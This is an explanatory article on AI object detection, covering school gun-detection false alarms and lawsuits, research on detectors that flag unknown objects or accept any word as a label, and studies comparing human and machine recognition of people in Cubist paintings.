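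If B is 100 times C, police should go whenever p is above about 1%. In the hypothetical district, p for an alarm from the software alone is just below this threshold. An alarm that has passed the stricter reviewers has an 18% chance of being real, so police should go, even though about four in five of these alarms would be false.

The difficulty is in the values of B and C. B is large only if police can arrive in time. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark. No police force responds that quickly, so an alert can prevent such a shooting only if a camera detects the gun well beforehand. The school had Omnilert's system, but the gun wasn't visible to the cameras running it.

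C depends on what the police do when they arrive. In Florida, the false alarm led to a lockdown, a search and some questions. At Kenwood, police drew several guns and might have shot a boy if he had panicked and run. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network also warned in The Washington Post that repeated false alarms can cause "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alerts seriously.

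Human review improves p, but perhaps by less than companies suggest. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so every image they see comes with a suggestion that it contains one. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer in that position who believes that seconds matter will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Alaimo doesn't really dispute this, saying that schools and police want the alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt". With that attitude, the district moves from the second row of the table towards the third.

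Someone can also keep reviewing the footage after police are sent and tell the officers on their way about any doubts, as the dispatchers in Florida did. This takes almost no effort and doesn't delay the response to a real gun. At Kenwood, the review had ruled out a gun 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

### Accuracy figures, lawsuits and rules

ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, a total that includes fake guns, according to its statement to Undark. Nobody can calculate the system's accuracy from that total without knowing how many alerts were false and how many guns it missed. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial systems work in schools or elsewhere. There are reports of successes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), for example, describes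 a district where an AI system identified six real firearms.

Maryland has ordered a two-year study. The interim report, the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), states that no weapon detection system is 100% accurate, that a person has to verify every alert, and that no definitive research shows these systems reduce incidents. Four of the state's 24 school districts were using AI to search video for weapons, and six were considering it.

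The courts may set stricter rules than the state has. In May 2026 a student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert for failing to detect the gun. The four Kenwood students sued the company, the county, and school and police officials in November. In *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says that Omnilert's staff missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. The students want damages and an order barring the district from using the system until it has adequate training and procedures for verifying alerts. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it on for human review.

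## Detectors that can answer "unknown" or take any word as a label

A school that adds "clarinet" to its detector's label list still has no label for trombones, umbrellas or crisp packets. Researchers have proposed two more general remedies. One lets a detector label an object "unknown" instead of giving it a listed name. This does little by itself for people in unusual clothes, because their correct label is "person". The other remedy replaces the fixed list with whatever words the user types in. It is more promising, but few studies seem to have tested it directly on people in unusual clothes.

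### Running the same picture many times

An early way to reject unknown objects relied on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. In 2017, Miller and colleagues left it on in the detector SSD, so that every pass over a picture used a slightly different network. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the picture through the detector up to 42 times. In one example, a single pass gave 9 boxes and 42 passes gave 393.
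2. Group the boxes that overlap by at least 0.95. The 393 boxes formed 29 groups.
3. Average the softmax confidences within each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the averages, H = −Σ q_k ln q_k, where q_k is the average confidence for label k. Entropy is zero if one label has all the confidence and highest if every label has the same amount.
5. Discard any group whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

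The striped coat from earlier had confidences of 0.83 for zebra, 0.11 for person, 0.04 for giraffe and 0.02 for background, which give an entropy of about 0.60. That is below the threshold of 0.64 that the researchers used in one example, so the detector would still report a zebra. If zebra and person swapped scores in half of the passes, both would average 0.47, the entropy would rise to 0.92, and the detector would discard the box without reporting a person. So the method can catch a label that changes from pass to pass, but not a mistake that the network makes every time.

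The researchers tested the method on 30,000 computer-generated pictures of rooms. The pictures contained 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were not on COCO's list. At its most accurate setting, ordinary SSD gave unlisted objects a name from the list 18,331 times. With ten passes, the new method matched SSD's overall accuracy and made 8,225 such errors.

In one of their real photographs, SSD drew two correct "person" boxes and labelled a drinks shelf "refrigerator" four times. When the researchers applied the entropy test to a single ordinary pass, it discarded both "person" boxes and kept two of the "refrigerator" boxes. With dropout, the detector kept one "person" box and no "refrigerator" boxes. This is only one picture, but it shows that a detector can be less certain about a real person than about an object it has mislabelled, so rejecting uncertain boxes can remove the person and keep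 the mistake.

### Learning a boundary around the known categories

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, proposed training the detector to recognise when an object lies outside its categories. They had no pictures of unknown objects to train on, so their method, Virtual Outlier Synthesis, creates artificial examples in the form of the numerical features that the network computes just before it scores the labels.

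For each category, the software calculates the average features of the training objects and how much they vary. It treats each category as a bell-shaped cloud around its average, draws random points from the cloud, and keeps only the very unlikely ones near the edge. These points stand in for unknown objects. The detector then learns to separate them from real training objects by means of a quantity called the energy:

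E = −ln(w_1 e^(s_1) + w_2 e^(s_2) + … + w_n e^(s_n))

Here s_k is the raw score for label k and w_k is a learned weight. A small extra network converts the energy into a probability that the object is known.

Energy reflects the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. With all weights set to 1 and background left out, the striped coat has an energy of about −4.2. If every raw score falls by 5, the energy rises to about 0.8, while softmax still gives zebra 0.83. The detector can therefore reject a box with weak evidence for every class. But a coat with bold stripes gives strong evidence for "zebra", so it may well pass as a known object.

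Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of known objects pass. At that setting, 47.5% of detections also passed on COCO pictures chosen to contain only unlisted objects, compared with 56.9% for the best earlier method. The detector's mAP on its own categories barely changed, at 48.9 compared with 48.7.

A filter could pass 95% of known objects and still reject every person in costume, if they made up 1% of those objects. This is a realistic worry because Wu and colleagues found that such software often rated birds with rare colours as very foreign.

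### What counts as an unknown object

A detector can learn about unknown objects from real, unlabelled examples instead of invented ones. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a deer that a driving detector labelled "pedestrian" with high confidence. The paper's method searches driving videos for unlabelled things, such as billboards and street lights, that look unlike the objects on the detector's list, and uses mixtures of their features as examples of the unknown. On driving data, it cut the share of detections of unlisted objects that were accepted as known by about 11 percentage points compared with the best earlier method.

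In *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022) add "unknown" to the label list. If a candidate box from the first stage of Faster R-CNN has a high score but barely overlaps any annotated object, their software labels it "unknown" for training. They argue that treating unfamiliar objects as background is dangerous, because a self-driving car trained in a city might then hit a wild animal on a country road.

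This approach depends on good annotations. If the annotators overlooked a person in the training pictures, the software might label that person "unknown" and train the detector to do the same. Annotators probably overlook people in camouflage or under blankets more often than others, since such people are harder to see.

*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) argues that "detect every unknown object" isn't a well-defined task. A car's tyre could be an object or just part of the car, and the detector can't determine which the user wants. *Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) raises the same question about a person's body parts and clothes. For somebody in a costume, a detector could draw one "person" box or several "unknown" boxes around the wings, mask and tail.

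Hosoya and colleagues suggest looking for unknown objects only within a broader category, such as animals or traffic signs. An app that recognizes 50 animal species would report an unfamiliar bird as an unknown animal but ignore an unfamiliar chair. They tested three existing methods this way and found none accurate enough for practical use. The methods did about as well as or worse than a simple check of confidence scores. Ammar and colleagues extended the idea to road scenes with several broad categories, and removed parts of objects, including clothing, from the list of things to find.

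When a person looks unusual, a broad category could be more useful than "unknown". If a detector can't decide between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for a woman pushing a bicycle, it could return "road user", which is correct and gives the car most of the information it needs.

### How many unknown objects these methods find

Montoya and colleagues found serious flaws in the benchmark that most researchers had used since Du and colleagues introduced it with Virtual Outlier Synthesis. Its test pictures were supposed to contain nothing from PASCAL VOC's list of categories, so that every detection would be a mistake. But 106 of the pictures showed people or parts of people, and 142 showed dining tables, which are both on the list. Detectors therefore lost points for correctly finding a person in these pictures, and filters gained points for rejecting that person.

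The old benchmark also scored only the boxes that a detector drew, so an object with no box had no effect on the result, even if it was the largest thing in the picture.

The new benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, has 7,767 pictures, which the researchers checked by hand and sorted by how closely the unknown objects resemble the detector's categories. For a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, the "near" sets contain things like zebras, which resemble horses, one of its categories, and the "far" sets contain less similar objects. The "farther" sets are for detectors trained on driving scenes, whose categories have even less in common with the test pictures.

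The table shows what happened to the unknown objects when the researchers tested Faster R-CNN with Virtual Outlier Synthesis. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Test set | Labelled "unknown" | Given a listed label | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 24.6% | 20.5% | 54.9% |
| COCO, far | 11.3% | 9.6% | 79.1% |
| COCO, farther | 4.7% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| OpenImages, near | 12.8% | 22.3% | 64.9% |
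| OpenImages, far | 7.1% | 6.3% | 86.6% |
| OpenImages, farther | 5.6% | 0.6% | 93.8% |

The detector missed most of the unknown objects, and it missed more of them the less familiar they were. The old measure, the share of detections wrongly classified as known, doesn't reflect this. It was almost identical on COCO's near and far sets, at 44.6% and 44.9%, although the detector found more than twice as many of the near objects.

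Other methods had similar trouble. On average, they correctly labelled about 14% of the near objects "unknown" and between 3% and 9% of the farther ones. Some removed wrong labels very well. With RT-DETR, a filter that compares each object with its nearest neighbours in the training data left only 0.8% of COCO's near objects with a listed label. But it labelled just 23% of the near objects "unknown", because RT-DETR had drawn no good box around the rest. Results depended heavily on the detector. The GEN method was among the best with Faster R-CNN, but with RT-DETR it found none of the near objects.

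These filters work only on boxes the detector has drawn, so they can't recover a person it scored as background. This kind of miss was the most common failure Miller and colleagues found when they traced the errors of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet in 2022. A filter for unknown objects probably wouldn't have caught the somersaulting Marines either, if the detector they faced drew no boxes around them.

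### What an "unknown" label does for a person

The effect of an "unknown" label depends on how the rest of the system responds to it. Suppose 100 people in costume walk in front of a car, and its detector labels 70 of them correctly and 20 incorrectly. The filter changes 14 of the 20 wrong labels to "unknown", but also 8 of the 70 correct ones.

| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
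| "Person" | 70 | 62 |
| Wrong label | 20 | 6 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 22 |
| Missed | 10 | 10 |

If the car doesn't brake for the wrong labels but does brake for unknown objects, the filter raises the number of people it brakes for from 70 to 84. If it also ignores unknown objects, the number falls from 70 to 62. The Tempe car was closer to the second case, because it treated objects labelled "other" as stationary.

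A car that stops for every unknown object, including drifting plastic bags, may cause rear-end collisions, and its passengers will soon want the feature turned off. The software could instead slow the car while it tracks the object, and brake fully only if the object is the size of a person or moves towards the car's path. Neither size nor movement depends on the label the detector gives the object.

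When a program counts visitors or searches video for a missing child, labeling a person "unknown" is still an error unless someone checks the image.

### Matching regions to words

An open-vocabulary detector doesn't have a fixed output for each label. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, describe how most of them work. One network converts a region of the picture into a list of numbers, and another converts each word or phrase into a list of the same length. Training on huge numbers of pictures and texts from the internet brings the lists for matching pictures and texts close together. The detector then compares the region r with each phrase t, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

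similarity = (r · t) / (|r| |t|)

The phrase with the highest similarity becomes the label. Users can change the phrases at any time without retraining the network.

Suppose the region with the striped coat has a similarity of 0.24 to "person" and 0.27 to "zebra". If the software multiplies these by 100 before applying softmax, "zebra" gets a confidence of 0.95. If the user adds the label "person in a striped coat" and its similarity is 0.30, the new label gets 0.95 instead. No fixed-list detector can accept a new label like this, but the method only helps if the user thinks of the coat in advance.

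### Why the words can still act as a closed list

Miller and colleagues point out that a detector accepting any word as a label still chooses only among the words it receives. Training it on almost everything on the internet doesn't remove this limit, although people sometimes assume it does. If the list contains "horse" but not "zebra", the detector may label a zebra as a horse, even if it was trained on thousands of zebra pictures.

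Researchers tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO pictures. For each picture, they supplied only the COCO labels for things that were not in it. For a picture of a person and a dog, for example, they supplied the other 78 labels, so every box the detector drew was a mistake.

The detectors made between about 113,000 and 1.5 million mistakes, or 23 to 300 per picture. The totals are this high because the researchers counted boxes at any confidence, and a confidence threshold would remove most of them. Two detectors averaged exactly 300 boxes per picture, which suggests they had reached a built-in limit.

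Confidence scores poorly separate these mistakes from the correct boxes that the same detectors draw when they have the full list. When the confidence threshold was low enough to keep 95% of the correct boxes, only 22% of the boxes kept were correct for the best detector. When the threshold was high enough that 95% of the boxes kept were correct, the best detector kept less than half of the correct boxes.

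When the researchers tried to solve this by giving image classifiers more words, accuracy fell as the list grew, because every new word was another chance to choose the wrong one. For a person in a striped coat, a full dictionary would add "referee", "deckchair" and "barcode" as alternatives to "person".

They also added meaningless words such as "braxl" to attract objects that match nothing else on the list. With 100 random words, the detector OV-DETR made 84% fewer mistakes, and its mAP fell only from 43.0 to 40.1. But adding random words to another detector, ViLD, made its confidence scores less useful for telling correct boxes from mistakes. Adding 100 random lists of numbers instead of words eliminated all of Detic's mistakes but also nearly all of its correct detections, and its mAP fell from 39.1 to 0.7.

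A missing word is less of a problem for finding people, because almost any user would include "person". But the detector may still mislabel someone if another word matches the costume better, as "zebra" did for the coat.

### Deciding first whether the object is there

Many newer systems avoid this competition by searching for one phrase at a time. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. As with separate sigmoids, a "person" search and a "zebra" search could both return somebody in a striped coat.

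Searching for one phrase creates a different problem, because the model may find something even when nothing matches. SAM 3 therefore computes a presence score for the whole picture, which is the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in it. It multiplies this by each candidate's own score:

final score = P(phrase is present) × P(candidate matches, given that the phrase is present)

If a clarinet looks like a rifle and gets a candidate score of 0.9, but the presence score for "rifle" is 0.2, the final score is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the model reports no rifle.

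The same multiplication could cause misses. Suppose a person in a bear costume gets 0.9 as a candidate for "person". If they stand alone in a forest and the presence score is only 0.2, the model misses them. If an ordinary hiker stands next to them, the presence score should be close to 1, and the model reports both. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction from the formula, but it would be easy to check by photographing the same costume with and without other people nearby.

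The presence score itself helped only slightly. Carion and colleagues measured how well the model judged whether a phrase applied to a picture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the presence score raised this from 0.77 to 0.82, though the model became slightly worse at outlining the objects that were there. Training on misleading phrases helped much more, raising the same measure from 0.44 to 0.68. The researchers added up to 30 phrases per picture that didn't apply to it, many chosen because they were easily confused with something in the picture, much as a gun detector can be trained on pictures of clarinets so that it learns to tell them from guns.

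SAM 3 scored 55.7 for boxes on the researchers' own benchmark, whose main score combines this judgement with the quality of the outlines or boxes. The best earlier detector they tested scored 24.5, and human annotators scored 74.0. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose multimodal model from Google, scored 14.4, but Google has released stronger models since, so that score is little evidence of how current multimodal models would perform.

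Multimodal models may be better at checking boxes than at drawing them. Carion and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2, another multimodal model, to judge whether SAM 3's outlines were good and whether it had found every match. Correcting SAM 3's answers with these models' judgements raised its outline score from 54.0 to 62.3, closing almost half the gap to the human score of 72.8.

Users can also draw a box around one example of an object instead of describing the object in words. On COCO, in pictures that contained the object, average precision rose from 58.8 with words alone to 76.8 with an example alone. The example came from the same picture, so part of the improvement comes from giving the model one of the correct boxes. Still, the feature suits costumes well. If the model misses twenty people in identical inflatable dinosaur suits, an operator could box one and probably find the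 rest.

### Tests on artwork and unusual people

The best evidence that open-vocabulary detectors cope with unfamiliar appearances comes from COCO-O, a test set of COCO's categories in unusual forms, including sketches, cartoons and paintings. The table gives average precision for three of the models Carion and colleagues compared.

| Model | COCO | COCO-O | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 45.7 | 35.3 | −10.4 |
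| LLMDet | 55.6 | 49.8 | −5.8 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | −0.7 |

SAM 3 did almost as well on the unusual pictures as on the ordinary photographs, a large improvement over the older models. But its training data is also much more varied, with 5.2 million annotated pictures in the main collection alone, so drawings and paintings may no longer be unfamiliar to it. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that SAM 3 is better at recognising things it has never seen. This matters most for people whose appearance is rare even on the internet, because they may still be unfamiliar to it. The scores are also averages over many categories, and don't show how well each model found people.

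Other work on art is less encouraging. *ODOV* (2025) introduced a benchmark whose categories and picture styles both differ from the training data. *ExDet* (2026) presents a detector designed for this task. Its examples include oil paintings, watercolours and cartoons in which an earlier detector often missed objects, and the new detector found more of them but still missed some. These are selected examples, without separate figures for people.

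*VisualOverload* (2025) asked multimodal models questions about crowded historical paintings. The three models whose results the researchers examined more closely did better than chance on most paintings. If the painted style itself had confused the models, they should have failed almost completely on many of them. The researchers attribute the errors to the questions and to small details. These results don't show whether the models can find everyone in a painting, because a model can answer a question correctly while overlooking half the crowd.

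The closest test on real people with unusual features is probably *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025), which searched for pedestrians by descriptions of their features, including some that were rare or absent in training. A model made for the task beat open-vocabulary detectors, especially on the unfamiliar features. But the test measures whether software can pick out the right pedestrian, not whether it detects a pedestrian at all.

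None of these studies tests people who are in costume, lying on the ground or wearing adversarial clothing. A good test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could photograph the same volunteers in the same places in ordinary clothes and in costume, search the photos for "person" with several models, and report misses separately from extra labels such as "bear". They could also run current models on the existing videos of adversarial clothes. A pattern computed for YOLO may not work on SAM 3, but results for other detectors varied too much to assume it will fail.

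### Speed and cost

Small fixed-list detectors remain common in cameras partly because they need little computing power. A shop's security camera may have only a modest built-in chip, which has to process several pictures every second, all day.

The dropout method was too slow for a car. Each pass took 0.05 seconds on 2017 hardware, so 42 passes took 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 23 metres. Miller and colleagues noted that repeating only the last part of the network would save time. Virtual Outlier Synthesis is much more practical because it needs only one pass and a small extra calculation.

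SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per picture on an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre chip, even when the picture contains more than 100 objects. In video, it runs at close to real time with about five objects at once. A school district with 100 cameras, each supplying five pictures a second, would need to process 500 pictures a second. At 30 milliseconds each, it would need 15 such chips to search for a single phrase.

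A small detector can search all the video and send only its alarms to a larger model, which takes less computing than running the larger model on everything. The hypothetical school district had about 1,000 alarms a year. Even if the larger model spent ten seconds on each, it would need less than three hours of computing a year. It could search each flagged picture for "clarinet" and "crisp packet" as well as "gun", and pass all the results to the human reviewer. But because it would examine only flagged pictures, it could correct false detections but not recover misses. A car that needs to find a person in an unusual costume would have to run the larger model on every picture, or use another sensor that doesn't depend on recognising the person.

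## People in Cubist paintings: human and machine recognition compared

Tests on artwork usually compare detectors with each other, so they don't show how hard the pictures are for people. In *Detecting People in Cubist Art*, Ginosar, Haas and colleagues (2014) tested 18 people and four detectors on the same 218 Picasso paintings. Cubist painters break a figure into pieces and show it from several sides at once, which makes it hard for people to recognise too.

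### The 2014 experiment

All 218 paintings have titles indicating that they show people, but the figures range from lifelike portraits to barely recognisable shapes. The participants, mostly undergraduates, each spent an hour on 146 of the paintings, about 25 seconds per painting. They drew boxes around the people and rated how lifelike the figures were from 1 to 5.

The paintings had no existing annotations, so the researchers defined each correct box by the median position of each corner across the participants' boxes. When they scored a participant, they left out that participant's own boxes. The scores therefore measure how well a participant or detector agrees with the typical judgment of other people, and a detector would lose points for finding a figure that every participant had overlooked.

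The researchers trained all four detectors on photographs of people from PASCAL VOC:

- Dalal and Triggs's detector compares each region with a single template of a whole person.
- DPM (deformable part models) uses several smaller templates that can shift relative to one another. It learns the parts automatically.
- Poselets also detects parts, but learns them from human annotations of the body. One of its parts is half a face together with the left shoulder.
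- R-CNN, a forerunner of Faster R-CNN, is a convolutional network with no explicit parts.

People don't give confidence scores, so the researchers couldn't calculate their average precision. They used the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most participants scored around 0.9. A few scored about 0.6 because they either didn't recognise the figures or misunderstood the instructions. For each detector, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best F1 on these paintings. This favours the detectors, because nobody could know that threshold in advance.

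The paper *You Only Look Once* (2015) introduced the YOLO detector and added it to the comparison. The table gives average precision for people in ordinary photographs and in the Picasso paintings.

| Detector | Photographs | Picasso | Best F1 on Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 59.2 | 53.3 | 0.59 |
| R-CNN | 54.2 | 10.4 | 0.23 |
| DPM | 43.2 | 37.8 | 0.46 |
| Poselets | 36.5 | 17.8 | 0.27 |
| Dalal and Triggs | not given | 1.9 | 0.05 |

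R-CNN scored higher than DPM on photographs, but its score fell by about four fifths on the paintings, while DPM's fell by only an eighth and YOLO's by a tenth. All three scored far below humans on the paintings.

### Why the Picasso scores are too high

Ginosar and colleagues warn that the paintings inflate average precision, because a single large figure often fills most of the canvas. If the figure's box covers 60% of the canvas, a box drawn around the whole canvas has an overlap of 0.6 and counts as correct, even if the detector recognised nothing. In a street photograph where the person's box covers 5% of the picture, a box around the whole picture has an overlap of only 0.05.

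Many of the VOC photographs also contain no people, so a detector can lose points on them by detecting people who aren't there. Every picture in the Picasso set contains at least one person. DPM's small drop is therefore poor evidence that it finds people in Cubist paintings almost as well as in photographs.

YOLO's small drop raises the same doubt. Its designers think it does well on art because it learns the size and shape of objects and where they commonly appear. That is plausible, but a detector that had learned to predict a large person in the middle of any picture would also do well on these portraits. Running YOLO on Picasso's still lifes would help distinguish the two explanations. If it often drew a large "person" box around a guitar and a bowl of fruit, its score on the portraits would be much weaker evidence that it recognizes the people in them.

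### How people and detectors declined

Ginosar and colleagues sorted the paintings into five groups by their average rating, from lifelike to abstract. People and detectors both did worse as the figures became more abstract. Dalal and Triggs's detector did poorly on all but the most lifelike group, while DPM and Poselets declined gradually, much as people did.

The researchers take this as support for the theory that the brain recognises objects by their parts. Cubist paintings rearrange a body but leave many of its parts intact. In one painting, DPM detected one of the two views of a split face and put the box for the whole body slightly to one side. In *Girl Before a Mirror*, Poselets correctly found a downturned face in profile but also marked a person facing away in the middle of the picture, where there was nobody.

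Similar declines are weak evidence of similar mechanisms. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) stresses the difference between a mechanism that is sufficient for a task and one that is necessary. Detecting parts may be sufficient for a gradual decline, but a system without explicit parts might decline gradually too. YOLO has no explicit parts, and it beat both part-based detectors on the same paintings, although its overall score doesn't show how it performed in each group.

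The ratings are also not independent of the human scores, because the same people provided both. Someone who couldn't find the figure in a painting would probably not have rated it "very lifelike". Checking whether people and detectors fail on the same paintings within a group would be more informative, since the performance of two systems can decline at the same rate even if they make different mistakes.

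### What training on other artworks changed

Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016), in *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, tested whether detectors do better on Picasso after training on other art. They assembled People-Art, a dataset of photographs, cartoons and pictures from 41 art movements, with a box around each person. They trained three versions of Fast R-CNN, the successor to R-CNN, on either VOC photographs or People-Art. The table shows their average precision on the Picasso paintings and on People-Art's test pictures.

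| Network inside Fast R-CNN | Picasso, trained on photographs | Picasso, trained on art | People-Art, trained on photographs | People-Art, trained on art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 29 | 45 | 36 | 46 |
| VGG1024 | 37 | 44 | 36 | 51 |
| VGG16 | 33 | 44 | 43 | 59 |

All three networks improved on Picasso, and CaffeNet improved the most, from 29 to 45. They still scored below YOLO, which reached 53 after training only on photographs, so the choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of training pictures. CaffeNet, the smallest network, scored slightly higher than the other two. Westlake and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had adapted too closely to less abstract art.

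Westlake and colleagues also found that R-CNN's method for proposing candidate boxes produced a good box for 99% of the people in the Picasso paintings. R-CNN's failure must therefore have come mostly from the network that scored the boxes. *You Only Look Once* partly attributes the failure to the proposal method, whose designers had tuned it for photographs, but these results rule out that explanation.

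The improvement shows that some of the errors came from the training distribution and not from a fixed limit of the detector. The network could also reuse some of what it had learned from photographs. Performance on art hardly suffered when the researchers froze the first three or four layers after training on photographs, but it fell rapidly when they froze more.

Some of the improvement came from training on a wider range of negative examples. By default, Fast R-CNN takes these from regions that partly overlap a person. Also allowing regions with no person in them raised average precision on People-Art's validation pictures from 33.7 to 42.5 for CaffeNet and from 43.9 to 50.0 for VGG16. The new examples included animals with faces and paintings without people, which may have taught the networks that brushstrokes are not a sign of a person. The best detector still labeled some animals as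 people.

It is less clear that the detectors learned to handle unfamiliar styles. Westlake and colleagues mention Picasso's Cubism among the styles in People-Art, so the training pictures probably included some similar to the test pictures. Training the detectors without any Cubist art would show how much the other styles help by themselves.

Another approach is to change only the style of the training pictures. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* (2021) describes StyleCOCO, a set of 58,672 training pictures made by giving photographs the look of artworks. Style transfer changes the colours and brushwork but mostly leaves eyes and arms where they were. If training on these pictures improved detection in Picasso's paintings as much as training on real art does, the main problem would be the unfamiliar colours and brushwork, whereas if it helped only with realistic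 paintings, the main problem would be the rearranged bodies.

Ginosar and colleagues cite research in which people, too, became better at recognising objects in Cubist paintings after repeated exposure. Their own participants had presumably seen cartoons and paintings since childhood, while the four detectors had trained only on photographs. Needing training on art therefore doesn't by itself distinguish a detector from a human viewer.

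GLIP, a more recent open-vocabulary detector, did well without any special training on art, though its original training data, like SAM 3's, may have included artworks. In *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024), it scored 56 for "person" on People-Art, averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Westlake and colleagues required an overlap of only 0.5 when VGG16 scored 59. By that easier standard, GLIP would probably have scored well above 59.

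### The argument that detectors don't recognise people

Errors like these lead many people to conclude that detectors don't recognise people at all, but only match image statistics, meaning regularities in the colours, textures and shapes of the training pictures. The argument needs three premises:

1. A system that recognises people can still find them when their surface appearance changes, and doesn't report them where there is only a superficial resemblance.
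2. Detectors fail at both, on pictures that people find easy.
3. These failures come from what the detector has learned and not from the way researchers tested it.

The first premise is too strict if it requires that the system never fail. The 2014 participants also made more mistakes as Picasso's figures became more abstract, and nobody would conclude that they can't recognise people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this double standard "anthropofabulation", scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. It would be fairer to require success over a wide range of appearances. Recognition would then be a matter of degree, and YOLO is better at it than Dalal and Triggs's detector.

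Human sight relies on statistical regularities too, such as faces having two eyes above a mouth, so the contrast between recognising and matching statistics is also misleading. Success at recognising people depends on which regularities a system uses and whether they still hold when the clothes, pose or style of painting changes.

### Texture, layout and regularities that people don't see

Good evidence supports the second premise. Lau and colleagues found that shuffling patches of a picture often left a wrong label unchanged. Computer-generated patterns on clothes can also make a detector miss a person any passer-by would see.

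But detectors also use the positions of features, not only local texture. Fast R-CNN normally divides each candidate box into a grid and records the strongest features in each cell, which gives later layers some information about position. Westlake and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, which kept the features but removed their positions. In networks trained on art, this change lowered average precision on People-Art from 59 to 40 for VGG16 and from 46 to 34 for CaffeNet. These scores were worse than those from keeping the grid and training on photographs.

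The layout of the body therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the measured effect is slightly too large. Without positions, the network also has less information for placing the edges of the box, and badly placed boxes count as errors.

Computed patterns are harder to explain away, but they may exploit real regularities. Suppose that a fine pattern of pixels, too faint for people to notice, surrounds 99% of the people in photographs and appears almost nowhere else. The pattern is good evidence of a person, though not evidence that people use, so a detector that relies on it will usually be right, even on new photographs. But somebody who disrupts the pattern can make the detector fail without changing anything a human would notice.

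Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, discuss a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labelled "gibbon" after tiny changes to every pixel. They argue that people may miss such changes because of the limits of their eyes, not because they have a different concept of a gibbon than the classifier does.

This reply weakens the claim that the detector has learned nothing real about people, but it doesn't make the detector safer. If a regularity holds in 99% of photographs but disappears when somebody puts on a printed shirt, a car that depends on it may still hit the wearer. The reply also applies better to invisible changes than to the bold patterns on adversarial clothes, which people can see and learn to ignore.

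Some errors may be artefacts, meaning predictable by-products of the way a detector works. A thermometer in direct sunlight gives too high an air temperature, but someone who knows why can correct the reading or even use it to estimate the strength of the sun. Researchers may be able to use a detector's errors in a similar way, but only if the errors are regular enough to predict. Ginosar and colleagues did this when they traced the misplaced body to one half of a split face.

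### Whether people can guess the machine's label

In eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose labels for pictures that researchers had computed to fool image classifiers. The experiments address one criticism of detectors, that their errors seem alien because no human would call a pattern of coloured lines a baseball. People are not normally asked to label such patterns.

In the first experiment, people looked at 48 meaningless patterns and guessed whether the classifier had given each one its actual label or another chosen at random from the same set. They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When people chose among all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the classifier more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the researchers didn't mention a machine and asked only, "What is this?"

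Zhou and Firestone suggest that classifiers lack the distinction people easily make between what something looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier can't express this difference because it has to choose the best label on its list. People limited to the same labels give many of the same answers.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement. The 88% includes everyone who matched the classifier on at least two of the 48 pictures, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. Somebody choosing at random has a 1 in 48 chance of a match each time:

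- P(no matches) = (47/48)^48 ≈ 0.36
- P(exactly one) = 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)^47 ≈ 0.37
- P(two or more) ≈ 0.26

By this rule, about 45% of people (0.26 plus half of 0.37) would count as agreeing with the classifier even if they guessed at random. The participants did better than that, but on average they matched the classifier on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on half or more.

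The agreement was also concentrated in a few of the 48 pictures. One of these, which the classifier labelled "chainlink fence", does look like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were relying on simple cues such as colour, so they ran a new experiment with ten of the pictures and four labels for each. People chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. That fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, when the alternatives shared the picture's obvious cue. For example, the classifier labelled a picture containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The classifier was more than 99% confident in its labels, even though the similar alternatives were also on its list.

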